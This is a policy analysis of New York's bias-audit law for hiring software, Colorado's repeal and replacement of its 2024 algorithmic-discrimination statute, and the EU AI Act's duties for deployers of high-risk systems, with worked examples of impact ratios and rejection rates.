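| No identifiable job or position | 62% of audits |
| Data from real use of the tool | 75% of reports |
| Test data | 16% of reports |
| Type of data unclear | 9% of reports |

The researchers also counted each breakdown separately, so one tool's results by sex and by race made two sets. On that count, 23% of the sets had a ratio below 0.8. All of these compared racial groups or combinations of race and sex, so none would have appeared if the law had required only comparisons by sex. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group. The rest showed no clear pattern.

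An impact ratio above 1 should be impossible, because the rule divides by the highest group's rate. Auditors got such ratios by dividing by a different group's rate. Suppose three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 45%. The third group's ratio is 0.75 if the auditor divides by the first group's rate, but 0.9 if the auditor decides that the first group is too small to be the benchmark and uses the second. Ignoring a group of five people may be sensible, but two auditors with the same data can then publish different results.

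### Counting ratios and counting audits

*Null Compliance* seems to contradict the finding that 53% of audits had a low ratio. It examined 13 different reports from 2023, containing 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. The paper puts the share above 0.8 at 96%, although nine ratios below 0.8 would leave nearly 98%.

The two studies' results differ mostly because one counted ratios and the other counted audits. In the sample audit that DCWP published to show employers what to do, 22 of the 23 ratios are above 0.8, and the other is 0.789. A count of ratios would show 96% passing, while a count of audits would show that the only audit contains a low ratio. The more ratios an audit has, the more likely it is to include a low one, even if nearly all are high. The studies also used different collections of documents, and Gerchick and colleagues had another year of audits to include.

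Neither figure shows how many tools treat people unfairly. The low ratio in the city's sample is for Native American women, of whom 7 out of 17 advanced. If one more had advanced, their ratio would have been 0.90. Some of the 53% must be cases like this one.

However, the published audits probably leave out some of the worst results, because employers have reasons to withhold them. According to *Null Compliance*, auditors said in interviews that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market break the four-fifths rule. These auditors have seen unpublished results, but they benefit when people believe that tools need auditing.

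### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Applicants can decline to state their sex or race. The auditor excludes those who decline from the ratios and reports how many there were. In several audits, the researchers found far more applicants with missing details than with known ones.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. If *x* applicants have unknown details, a group's true selection rate must lie within these limits:

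(known selected) ÷ (known applicants + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (known selected + *x*) ÷ (known applicants + *x*)

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that none of them advanced, and the upper limit assumes that all of them did.

In the earlier example, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advanced. If there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex and all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 26.7% (40 of 150), if none of the 50 advanced, to 60% (90 of 150), if all did. Dividing by the men's 50% gives a ratio between 0.53 and 1.2, but the published figure would still be 0.8.

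Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios in the audits that gave enough information could have been below 0.8. The researchers also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants have the same mix of sex and race as the known ones. In the example, 25 of the 50 unknown applicants would then be women, and the impact ratio for women could lie between 0.64 and 1.04. Under the milder assumption, 28% of the ratios in the audits could have been below 0.8.

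These percentages measure how much the audits leave uncertain. They are poor estimates of how many tools have a problem, because even the milder version is calculated by assuming that every unknown woman advanced or that none did. If the 25 women had advanced at the same rate as the others, the ratio would have stayed at 0.8. But the researchers reviewed the literature on how employers collect such data and concluded that the missing people probably don't resemble the rest.

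Auditors could reduce the uncertainty with almost no extra work by publishing the selection rate of the 50 applicants whose sex is unknown. The employer already knows which of them advanced. If 45% did, like everyone else, there is less reason to worry, but if only 10% did, the employer ought to find out who they are. The law requires auditors to publish the number of unknown applicants but not their selection rate, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend adding.

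### Pooled data, repeated results and random scores

The rules let several employers rely on one audit of a tool they all use, with their applicants pooled. Each employer must contribute its own data unless it has never used the tool. The rules set no minimum share, so an employer can contribute 1% of the applicants and post the result as its own audit.

Suppose the Manhattan employer's 1,000 applicants are pooled with 9,000 from other employers. The other employers interviewed the same share of men and women, a quarter of their 5,400 men and a quarter of their 3,600 women. In the whole pool, 1,500 of 6,000 men (25%) and 960 of 4,000 women (24%) got interviews, so the ratio is 0.96. The Manhattan employer's own ratio is still 0.6, but readers can't learn that from the audit.

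Pooling can also produce a gap that no employer has. Suppose a software company interviews half of its 900 male and half of its 100 female applicants, while a retailer interviews a tenth of its 100 male and a tenth of its 900 female applicants. Each interviews men and women at the same rate, but together they interview 46% of the men and 14% of the women, a ratio of 0.30.

Pooling makes sense for small employers, which have too few applicants for their own figures to mean much. A pooled audit is also a reasonable check on the product, since a fault in the model should appear across many customers. But it hides differences between employers that would help show whether a fault lies in the tool or in how employers use it, even though the vendor's auditor often has the data to calculate ratios for each employer.

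Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures, with no explanation, in audits posted by different employers, including JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. All the repeated results were in audits by DCI Consulting Group, and all but one described tools from HireVue, a vendor of hiring assessments. Pooled data, a single underlying audit or coincidence might explain the repetition.

The rules allow test data when there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit. The auditor must explain why real data was unavailable and where the test data came from. In one audit, the tool's scores came from a Python function that generates random numbers. Random scores don't depend on a person's group, so with 1,000 people in each of two groups they would almost never give a ratio below 0.8, however the tool scores real applicants. In another audit, every group had exactly the same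 selection rate. An inspector who checked only that the table was there would pass both audits.

### One employer's audit from 2026

The accounting and consulting firm PwC posted a more substantial audit this year but reserved the right to argue that the law doesn't cover its tool. PwC's *Independent Bias Audit* (2026) starts from 95,715 records of applications made between June 2025 and April 2026. Women's impact ratio was 0.97. Asian applicants had the lowest ratio of any racial group, 0.81, because 70.3% of them passed, compared with 86.2% of applicants of two or more races.

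The impact ratio for Asian applicants was 0.81, just above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, partly because most applicants passed. But 29.7% of Asian applicants failed, compared with 13.8% of the highest-scoring group, so they were more than twice as likely to be rejected. If Asian applicants had passed at the highest group's rate, about 6,650 more of them would have advanced. When pass rates are high, an impact ratio makes a large difference in rejection rates look small, and the four-fifths rule does not flag it.

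The gap does not prove that the tool is biased. Applicants may differ in ways that matter to the job or that an employer may lawfully consider, such as needing a work visa. The figures also may not describe the tool's decisions, because PwC had not yet deployed it when the audit took place. The summary doesn't make clear whether "passed" means that the tool approved an old application or that PwC did so without it. In the second case, the audit measured the process that the tool was about to replace.

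The table by race covers 83,358 applications, over 12,000 fewer than the original records. PwC attributes the difference to incomplete applications, applications flagged for manual review and applicants of unknown race, without giving a number for each. The number of unknown applicants is one of the few things the rules explicitly require.

### Groups too small to count

An auditor may leave out a group's impact ratio if the group makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the exclusion and still publish the group's size and selection rate. *Null Compliance* found that employers had omitted 20% of impact ratios on these grounds, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

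Small groups produce unreliable ratios, as the 17 Native American women in the city's sample show, but a percentage is a poor way to identify such groups. The city's other sample audit has 168 applicants, and one of its groups consists of four men. They are 2.4% of the applicants, so their ratio has to stay in. PwC's audit has no row for women of two or more races, although its other rows imply that there were about 1,400 of them. That is around 1.7% of the applicants whose race PwC knew, so the rule would permit the omission. A minimum number of people, say 30, would have treated both cases more sensibly.

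Some auditors would abolish the exclusion. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, point out that several groups are below 2% of New York's population, so an audit of applicants who mirrored that population could omit them every year. One such group is men of two or more races, who numbered about 105,000 in the 2020 census. Without any exclusion, though, employers with few applicants would publish many ratios that depend on one or two people.

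### What equal ratios leave out

A tool that chose applicants by lottery would ignore their qualifications but still get an impact ratio close to 1.0 in any large audit. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out more generally that equal ratios don't establish that a model judges people accurately or without bias. They also stress that an audit of the model covers only one stage of hiring, so it shows who received a high score but not who got an offer.

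An audit can also make a sound tool look biased. If the men applying for a job have more relevant experience than the women, the tool may give women a lower impact ratio. Testing it on paired résumés that differ only in sex or race can help distinguish bias from differences between applicants.

Two projects from 2026 do roughly this. *AgentFairBench* tests AI agents on invented profiles whose names suggest different groups. It records the impact ratio, how often changing the name alone reverses a decision, and any difference in scores where the decisions look equal. For example, an agent might advance two candidates with identical qualifications but score one 91 and the other 83. That difference wouldn't show up in the selection rates, but it would matter if the employer raised its cut-off above 83. The developers call the test a screen to run before deployment and say that passing it does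 not replace an audit of real applicants.

The other project checks decisions one at a time. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, replaces an applicant's sex, race and closely related details with those of the favoured group and scores the applicant again. If the decision changes, the software flags it for a person to review. In Barach's test, reviewing 5% of decisions this way found 55% of the people the tool had harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership.

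The result mainly shows that the ranking fits Barach's definition of a harmed person, which is someone whose rejection disappears under the same substitution. The data also came from a census income survey and a criminal risk assessment rather than from hiring. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio but did not bring it to parity, since details that count as merit, such as education, still correlate with sex and race. Even so, an employer that learned which decisions had changed could act on them, while an impact ratio of 0.7 doesn't show which decisions to examine. Both methods require the auditor to run the tool, which the vendor may not allow.

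### The auditors' defence and their repairs

The firms that perform these audits defend the basic approach but criticise many of the details. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the auditing software company Eticas.ai, welcome the law and understand why the city chose the impact ratio. An auditor can calculate it from the employer's records alone, without knowing which rejected applicants would have done the job well. The employer doesn't know that either, because it never hired them. The city's rules are only a minimum, so an employer that wants a better audit can buy one.

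Few auditors have a commercial reason to measure more than the law requires. Eticas describes its product for the New York law, ITACA_144, as a "lite" version of its main auditing software, and sells it at a fraction of the price of a manual audit. An employer that must produce a table of ratios, and faces no consequences for what the table contains, will probably choose the cheapest product. Cheaper audits might bring more employers into compliance, but they won't make the ratios more informative.

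Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the law to specify the data. Auditors can currently use data from any period and any place, and the mix of applicants in some published audits suggested to them that the data came from outside New York. They would limit audits to the previous 12 months and to hiring relevant to the city. They also note that auditors depend on the data their clients supply. They propose that regulators pick a small share of audited systems and run each one again in full, with the developer and the auditor present. These random checks would probably improve audits more than a better formula would, because a formula can't correct for the wrong data.

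BABL AI, one of the three busiest auditors, would also change what an audit concludes. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) propose a "criterion audit" modelled on financial audits. The auditor publishes a list of conditions that a system must meet, checks each against evidence, and passes or fails the system. The company being audited normally runs the tests itself, and the auditor examines how it ran them. This keeps the auditor from judging its own work, but Lam and colleagues accept that testing by the auditor protects better against rubber-stamping.

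A verdict would help a job applicant more than a table of 23 ratios, but the verdicts published so far have all been favourable. Gerchick and colleagues found that BABL AI's reports said tools had passed its standards, in some cases when sex or race was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published BABL AI audit with a failing result, possibly because clients who fail don't publish. Another auditor's dashboard marked every result green although the audit used only test data, and one vendor announced that an audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias. The current law doesn't require such claims to be supported by the audit's numbers.

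All of these firms would earn more if the law required longer audits. But Gerchick and colleagues, who did not sell audits, independently made several of the same criticisms. They too want auditors to use the thresholds that employers actually apply and to explain where their data came from.

### Whether an audit has led to a changed tool

No documented case has emerged of a vendor or employer changing its software because of a Local Law 144 audit. This is only weak evidence that none has, because a vendor that quietly retrained a model would have little reason to announce that the old one was unfair.

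The audits do not help show whether the tools changed between years. Gerchick and colleagues compared 13 pairs of reports from 2023 and 2024, and nearly all the pairs used the same auditor and the same type of data in both years. Some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, so they could not have shown a change. The researchers also could not rely on version numbers to tell whether any of the tools had been altered between reports.

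If a vendor's lowest ratio rises from 0.72 to 0.85 in a year, the vendor may have fixed the model. It may also have pooled data from more customers, attracted different applicants, or lost the details of applicants who did badly. If the low ratio belonged to a small group, it could have risen by chance. The published reports rarely contain enough information to tell these explanations apart.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend two useful additions. Each audit would include the tool's version number, and the employer would have to state who reviewed the results and how it decides whether to update the tool in response. An employer could still read the audit and change nothing, but it would have to say so on its website.

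## Why Colorado repealed its deployer duties before they applied

Under New York's law, an employer can publish a poor audit and change nothing. Colorado's 2024 statute would have required deployers to act against discrimination as well as document their efforts, and it covered lending, housing, health care and education in addition to hiring. The state repealed it before any deployer had to comply, so it provides no evidence on whether such duties reduce harm. The repeal does show which duties the state's politicians were willing to keep.

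### What the 2024 statute would have required

The central duty in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The statute defined this as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected trait, such as age, disability, religion, sex or race. A Colorado employer whose ranking tool marked down applicants over 50 would have had to deal with the problem, whereas a New York audit would not have covered age bias.

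The statute also gave deployers several more specific duties. They had to:

- run a risk-management programme that was reasonable for a firm of their size, using a recognised framework such as that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology;
- assess the impact of each high-risk system every year, and again within 90 days of any substantial modification;
- review each system every year to make sure that it was not causing discrimination;
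- tell people before a decision that the system would play a substantial part in it;
- give anyone who received an adverse decision the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible;
- notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had discriminated.

Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the tool on their own data. They still had to take reasonable care, give notices and hear appeals.

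The impact assessment had to describe the system's purpose, its data, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against that risk. It did not have to include selection rates for any group, and the deployer only had to report what it reasonably knew or could find out. An employer that interviewed 25% of the men who applied and 15% of the women could have written a detailed assessment without calculating either rate. The attorney general could demand a copy, but the statute exempted the assessment from the state's open-records law, so the public would not have seen it.

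### Whether the presumption rewarded care or documents

The law presumed that a compliant deployer had taken reasonable care, but only in suits by the attorney general, who could try to rebut the presumption. It did not extend to lawsuits under other laws, so it would not have directly protected an employer against a rejected applicant's discrimination claim.

Suppose three Colorado employers each have an impact ratio of 0.6 and complete the same programme, forms and notices. The first calculates the ratio and interviews further down the list. The second calculates it, records it in the assessment and does nothing. The third never calculates it and writes that it knows of no risk. All three would probably start with the presumption in their favour. The attorney general could rebut it most easily against the second, whose assessment contains the evidence. The office would have to obtain the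 third employer's hiring records, work out the ratio itself and show that the employer should have foreseen the gap.

Other parts of the statute would have discouraged firms from avoiding evidence of discrimination. An honest yearly review is hard to do without comparing groups, and a firm that skipped the review would have lost the presumption that it had used reasonable care. A firm could also have defended itself by proving that it had found a violation through testing, internal review or user feedback, cured it, and otherwise followed a recognised framework. That defence would have rewarded an employer that checked for discrimination. But a firm that checked and found discrimination would have had to report itself within 90 days.

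The presumption would probably have rewarded documents in most cases and care only where the attorney general investigated. The statute let the attorney general change this by writing rules on how a deployer earned the presumption. A rule requiring selection rates by group would have greatly weakened the third employer's position, but the office never issued any rules under the 2024 statute.

### From signature to repeal

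Governor Polis signed the statute in May 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, according to the National Law Review. Legislators tried to revise it in a special session in August 2025. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of the statute, proposed replacing most of its duties with disclosures and making developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for violations.

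Deployers favored joint liability because they did not want to pay alone for a fault in a vendor's model. Technology companies objected that they would have to pay for customers' conduct they could not control. The two sides could not agree, and legislators passed only a postponement to 30 June 2026, as Werner (2024) explains in a later update to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*.

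The governor then convened a task force. It spent six months on a new framework meant to balance the interests of businesses and consumers, according to the Colorado House Democrats. In March 2026 it produced a draft bill, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), which would have repealed and replaced the whole statute.

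xAI sued in April, arguing among other things that the 2024 statute violated its right to free speech. The US Justice Department joined the case later that month on xAI's side. It argued that the statute denied people equal protection of the laws, partly because its definition of algorithmic discrimination left out tools used solely to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the Senate on 7 May and the House on 9 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Rodriguez sponsored this bill too, and several Republican senators co-sponsored it. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, Rodriguez said that people turned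 down for a job or housing by automated technology "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision". His statement defends explanation and correction, which the new law kept. The 2024 statute had also required firms to look for discrimination themselves.

The task force had drafted its bill before xAI sued, so the lawsuit probably was not the main cause of the repeal. It may have hurried legislators, but they already had a deadline of 30 June. Because xAI mainly builds AI systems, its lawsuit is also weak evidence of how employers, banks or landlords viewed their own duties.

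In July, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had repealed two months earlier.

### What the new law dropped and kept

The new law removes the duties that would have made deployers examine their own systems, and most of the remaining duties concern what deployers tell the people affected.

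| Duty | 2024 statute | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Required | Dropped; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk-management programme | Required | Dropped |
| Yearly impact assessment and review | Required | Dropped |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | Dropped |
| Notice before the decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
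| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons and the system's contribution | The system's role, within 30 days; more information on request |
| Correction of wrong data | Required | Instructions on request; scores and predictions excluded |
| Human review | On appeal, where technically feasible | On request, where commercially reasonable |
| Records | Assessments, for three years after last use of the system | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision |
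| Presumption of reasonable care | Yes | None |

The new law is stricter than the 2024 statute on human review. The 2024 statute did not define the review, so a manager could have glanced at the score and confirmed it. Under the new law, the reviewer must consider the primary evidence, such as the résumé itself, and have enough information to understand the main factors behind the score. The new law is also broader in that it has no exemption for small firms, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*. It largely exempts health-care providers, except when they make employment decisions.

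Reviewing individual decisions would do little to close a gap between groups. Suppose the Manhattan employer were in Colorado. It would have to send explanations to the 790 applicants it did not interview. If 5% of them asked for a review, reviewers would have about 40 cases. If half of those applicants were women and reviewers reversed a quarter of the decisions in each group, five more women and five more men would get interviews. The women's selection rate would rise from 15% to 16.25% and the men's from 25% to 25.8%, so the impact ratio would rise from 0.60 to 0.63. Even if all ten reversals went to women, the ratio would reach only 0.70.

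Those ten people would be better off, and the employer would spend only 20 hours on reviews at half an hour each. But nothing in the new law would lead the employer to calculate the ratio. The employer must keep only the records needed to show that it sent notices and handled requests, so the attorney general might not find the ratio in them either.

### Fault and penalties

The new law settles the 2025 dispute mostly in the developers' favour, because it divides fault between developer and deployer and creates no new joint liability. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for.

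Suppose a vendor's manual tells employers to read every résumé, but its brochure advertises automatic shortlisting. An employer relies on the brochure and interviews only applicants who score at least 80. The vendor would probably still share the fault, because it marketed that use. If the brochure and the contract also ruled out automatic shortlisting, the employer would probably bear the fault alone. Vendors therefore have a reason to describe the intended use narrowly, which could give employers clearer instructions or just move the risk onto them.

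Deployers gained some protection, including a ban on contracts that make them pay for a vendor's own discrimination. A vendor must also give deployers the information they need for their explanations and tell them if it withholds any.

Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties and consumer rights. A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, which carries a civil penalty of up to $20,000 under Colorado's consumer-protection law. If an employer failed to send 790 explanations and a court counted each as a violation, the theoretical maximum penalty would be $15.8 million.

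The risk is much smaller in practice. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a firm 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A firm that didn't know about the law could do nothing until it received a letter, then comply and pay no penalty, although people it had already rejected might never learn how to challenge the decision. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the 2026–27 financial year to implement the law, which covers hiring, lending, housing, education and public benefits. It assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post, or two days a week, and for part of the year that time would be spent working on the rules.

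### The rules and the lawsuit in December 2026

Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by 1 January 2027. The office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* sets out the process, which began with a first draft on 11 August, followed by a revised draft on 6 October and a hearing on 26 October. There was no sign of a final version by early December.

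The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would restore part of what legislators had removed. The new law requires a deployer to describe the tool's role in an adverse decision. The draft would also require the deployer to give the principal reasons for the decision, and citing its internal standards would not be enough. If a score was one of the principal reasons, the deployer would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it.

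A woman who was turned down for an interview could therefore learn that she scored 74 and that the software had used her employment history. If that history left out five years of work, she could ask the employer to correct it and have a person reconsider her application. She could not demand a different score, because the right to correction covers facts, not predictions. If the vendor passed on the reasons, the explanation would give her much more to act on than a New York audit does, though it wouldn't tell her how other women had done.

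Businesses object that the drafts go too far. The law firm Seyfarth warns employers in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) that the rules mean more work than the statute suggests. Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for the duties to start at least 12 months after the final rules or, failing that, for a grace period or staged deadlines. The request has some merit, since a firm that gets the final wording in late December can hardly redesign its rejection letters by January, though firms have known the main duties since May.

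Consumer groups think the drafts are too weak. Kara Williams of the privacy organisation EPIC testified that "many of the draft rules will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility". The two sides disagree partly about which tools the law covers. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the August draft asked the public to choose between two tests, and the choice will decide whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools. New York's three-part test shows how much such a choice can matter.

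The deadline for xAI's motion in its lawsuit, and therefore the end of the court's ban on enforcement, also depends on when the attorney general adopts the rules. If the attorney general adopted them on 31 December, xAI filed at the deadline on 28 January and the court took three months to decide, the ban would last until 12 May 2027. The replacement law avoids some of the original objections because it no longer defines algorithmic discrimination, but a company could still argue that compulsory explanations violate its right to free speech.

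Other states have continued to regulate this area. Zweifel-Keegan describes California's rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that duties under Connecticut's new AI law began on 1 October 2026.

### Colorado's insurance law

Colorado already requires one group of deployers, insurers, to examine their algorithms. Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other traits. It directs the insurance commissioner to write rules for each type of insurance, requiring insurers to test their systems and report to the state. The first rules, on governance and risk management for life insurers, took effect in November 2023, and the commissioner later extended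 them to car and health insurers.

The insurance law is the closest Colorado has come to putting the 2024 statute's approach into practice. There do not appear to be any public results showing whether insurers found unfair gaps, changed their models and then charged or covered people differently, so the effect of the law's duties is unclear.

The insurance law has lasted, while the broader statute has not. The 2024 statute treated insurers subject to the insurance law as already compliant. The replacement does the same for their insurance business, but not for their hiring. The insurance duties may have survived because they bind a limited number of firms that already answer to a specialist regulator. Insurers are used to filing reports on their pricing, whereas many of the employers and landlords under the 2024 statute had never dealt with a regulator about software. Other differences between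 the laws could also explain the outcome.

### What the repeal says about durability and cost

Duties to examine a system were harder to keep in Colorado than duties to inform people. This doesn't mean that deployer duties are politically weaker than developer duties, because legislators also dropped the 2024 statute's requirement that developers use reasonable care. Developers must still document their tools for deployers, and deployers must still explain their decisions to applicants.

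The delays may lead employers in Colorado and elsewhere to wait the next time a legislature sets a compliance date, particularly now that the EU has postponed its own high-risk duties. Colorado employers that paid for an impact assessment in 2025 to meet the original deadline spent money on a duty that never applied, and those that waited avoided the expense.

The Colorado case provides little information about how much the duties would have cost. Businesses feared the expense, but firms' estimates before a law takes effect are forecasts by parties that want a weaker law. Crenshaw complained in October that the attorney general's office had published no quantitative analysis of the cost of even the new rules.

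If the new law takes effect, Colorado, unlike New York's city government, will have to publish regular figures on its own enforcement. In January 2028 and January 2029, the attorney general must report how many cases the office has brought against developers and deployers, how many firms received time to fix a violation, and how many of those firms failed to fix it. The reporting duty then expires along with the 60-day grace period. The reports will not show whether fewer people suffered unfair decisions.

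## What the EU asks of deployers, and how similar duties have worked

Colorado dropped the duties that would have made deployers examine their own systems, while the EU kept its version but postponed it. From 2 December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act will bind deployers of high-risk systems in fields such as hiring, credit and education, and Article 27 will require public bodies and some financial firms to carry out an impact assessment. No deployer has had to comply with either article yet, so evidence on their effects must come from older schemes under which organisations assess and publish similar things, and from experiments on how well people supervise software.

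### Duties already in force

European deployers already have some duties under the Act, but none requires them to check how a system treats different groups.

Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited certain uses of AI. An employer may not, for example, use AI to infer its workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. On 2 December 2026 two more bans took effect, on using AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent and on using it to make child sexual abuse material. A deployer breaks the new bans only if it uses a system in order to make such material, so an accidental output is not a breach. Breaking any of these prohibitions carries the Act's largest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

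Disclosure duties followed in August 2026. Deployers must label deepfakes and tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person, such as a newspaper editor, has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The oldest general duty has become weaker. Deployers originally had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning enough understanding to use AI systems sensibly. Since 27 July 2026 they need only take measures to support it, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendments, describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. Legislators wanted to spare smaller firms the burden. A regulator could in principle have tested staff under the old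 wording, but an attendance list from a training course may now be enough. Diversity training did little to change who became a manager in American workplaces, so AI training checked only by attendance is unlikely to achieve much.

### Article 26, duty by duty

Suppose the Manhattan employer opens an office in Dublin in 2028 and leases a résumé-ranking tool that first went on sale that year. The Act lists recruitment software as high-risk, so the employer must comply with Article 26. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current text.

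The employer must take technical and organisational measures to use the tool according to the provider's instructions. If the instructions tell customers not to reject anyone on the score alone, and recruiters reject everyone below 80, the employer is in breach. If the instructions are vague, they contain few specific requirements for the employer to breach.

**Human oversight.** The employer must assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee the tool. The employer can organise their work as it likes. The Act does not specify how many decisions they should check or how to tell whether they do this well.

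**Input data.** An employer that controls the data going into the tool must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. If the employer's application form cuts off résumés after two pages, the data will omit older applicants' early jobs, and only the employer can fix that.

An employer that scores job applicants with software must keep the software's automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs under its control. If the software runs on the vendor's servers, the employer may have no logs to keep. An applicant who learns after seven months that software scored her could find that the employer has already deleted the logs.

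**Information.** The employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them. It must also tell applicants when it uses one on them, because the duty to inform covers anyone about whom a listed system makes or helps make a decision. New York requires ten business days' notice and a list of the qualifications the tool assesses, but Article 26 requires neither. The Act separately gives people the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

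The employer must monitor the tool in line with the instructions. If it has reason to think the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay, and suspend its use. It must also report serious incidents. Banks can meet the basic monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law.

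The duty to suspend is the most important difference from New York's law, under which an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. If the Dublin office found that it was interviewing 25% of men and 15% of women because of the tool, it would struggle to argue that it had no reason for concern. But nothing in Article 26 requires it to calculate those rates. An employer that never checks will rarely have a reason to suspend the tool, so employers in Europe also have an incentive not to check, perhaps a stronger one, because finding a problem means losing the tool.

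A breach of Article 26 can cost a large firm up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with $1,500 per violation in New York.

### Article 27 and the impact assessment

Some deployers must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, for nearly all the listed high-risk uses. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A public hospital that ranks job applicants with the tool would need an assessment, but the Dublin employer would not if it is an ordinary retailer.

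The assessment has six parts:

1. the process in which the deployer will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will use it;
3. the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
5. how the deployer will carry out human oversight;
6. what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and its arrangements for complaints.

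Most of this is description, and the hospital could complete all six parts without testing the tool or calculating a selection rate. No independent person has to check its answers. The hospital may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one by the provider. It must update the information when it believes something has changed.

After finishing the assessment, the deployer sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The authority doesn't have to approve the assessment or reply, and the deployer can use the system without waiting. Public authorities must also register their use of the system in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment's findings and of any data protection impact assessment. They may not use a listed system that its provider has failed to register. The public will be able to read most of these entries, but those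 for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a closed section and leave out the summaries. A bank has to send its credit-scoring assessment to the authority but doesn't have to publish any of it.

Article 27 is also missing from the Act's list of duties with maximum fines. Member states must set penalties for any infringement, so national law can fill the gap, but each state decides how far to fine its own public bodies. Some of the organisations with the fullest duty to assess may therefore face no fine for skipping the assessment.

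The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, invites comments on the form until 15 January 2027. The Commission's AI Office wrote the questionnaire with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and is recruiting deployers to try it on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, which will also be available as an online tool. A common form will make assessments easier to compare, but also easier to fill in without thinking, much like the risk-management templates that Colorado's deployers might have bought.

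### What the 2026 amendment changed besides the dates

The European Union's amending regulation left Article 26 itself untouched, but several changes elsewhere affect what deployers will do.

The most useful change lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. European data protection law normally restricts such processing, and the Act's original exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. A deployer must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must also secure the sensitive data, delete it afterwards and not pass it to other parties. Read strictly, the ban on sharing could stop the Dublin employer from giving records of applicants' ethnicity to an outside auditor, which is how New York's audits work. The new article removes an excuse for not testing for bias, but it states that it creates no obligation to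 test.

Other changes mostly reduce the burden on deployers. A deployer can now copy relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment into its fundamental rights assessment, or refer to them. Medium-sized firms that have outgrown the legal definition of a small business now face the lower of the two maximum fines instead of the higher. For a firm with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for breaching Article 26 falls from €15 million to €3 million. The Commission must now issue guidelines on Article 26. Equality bodies can obtain a deployer's documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the deployer if necessary.

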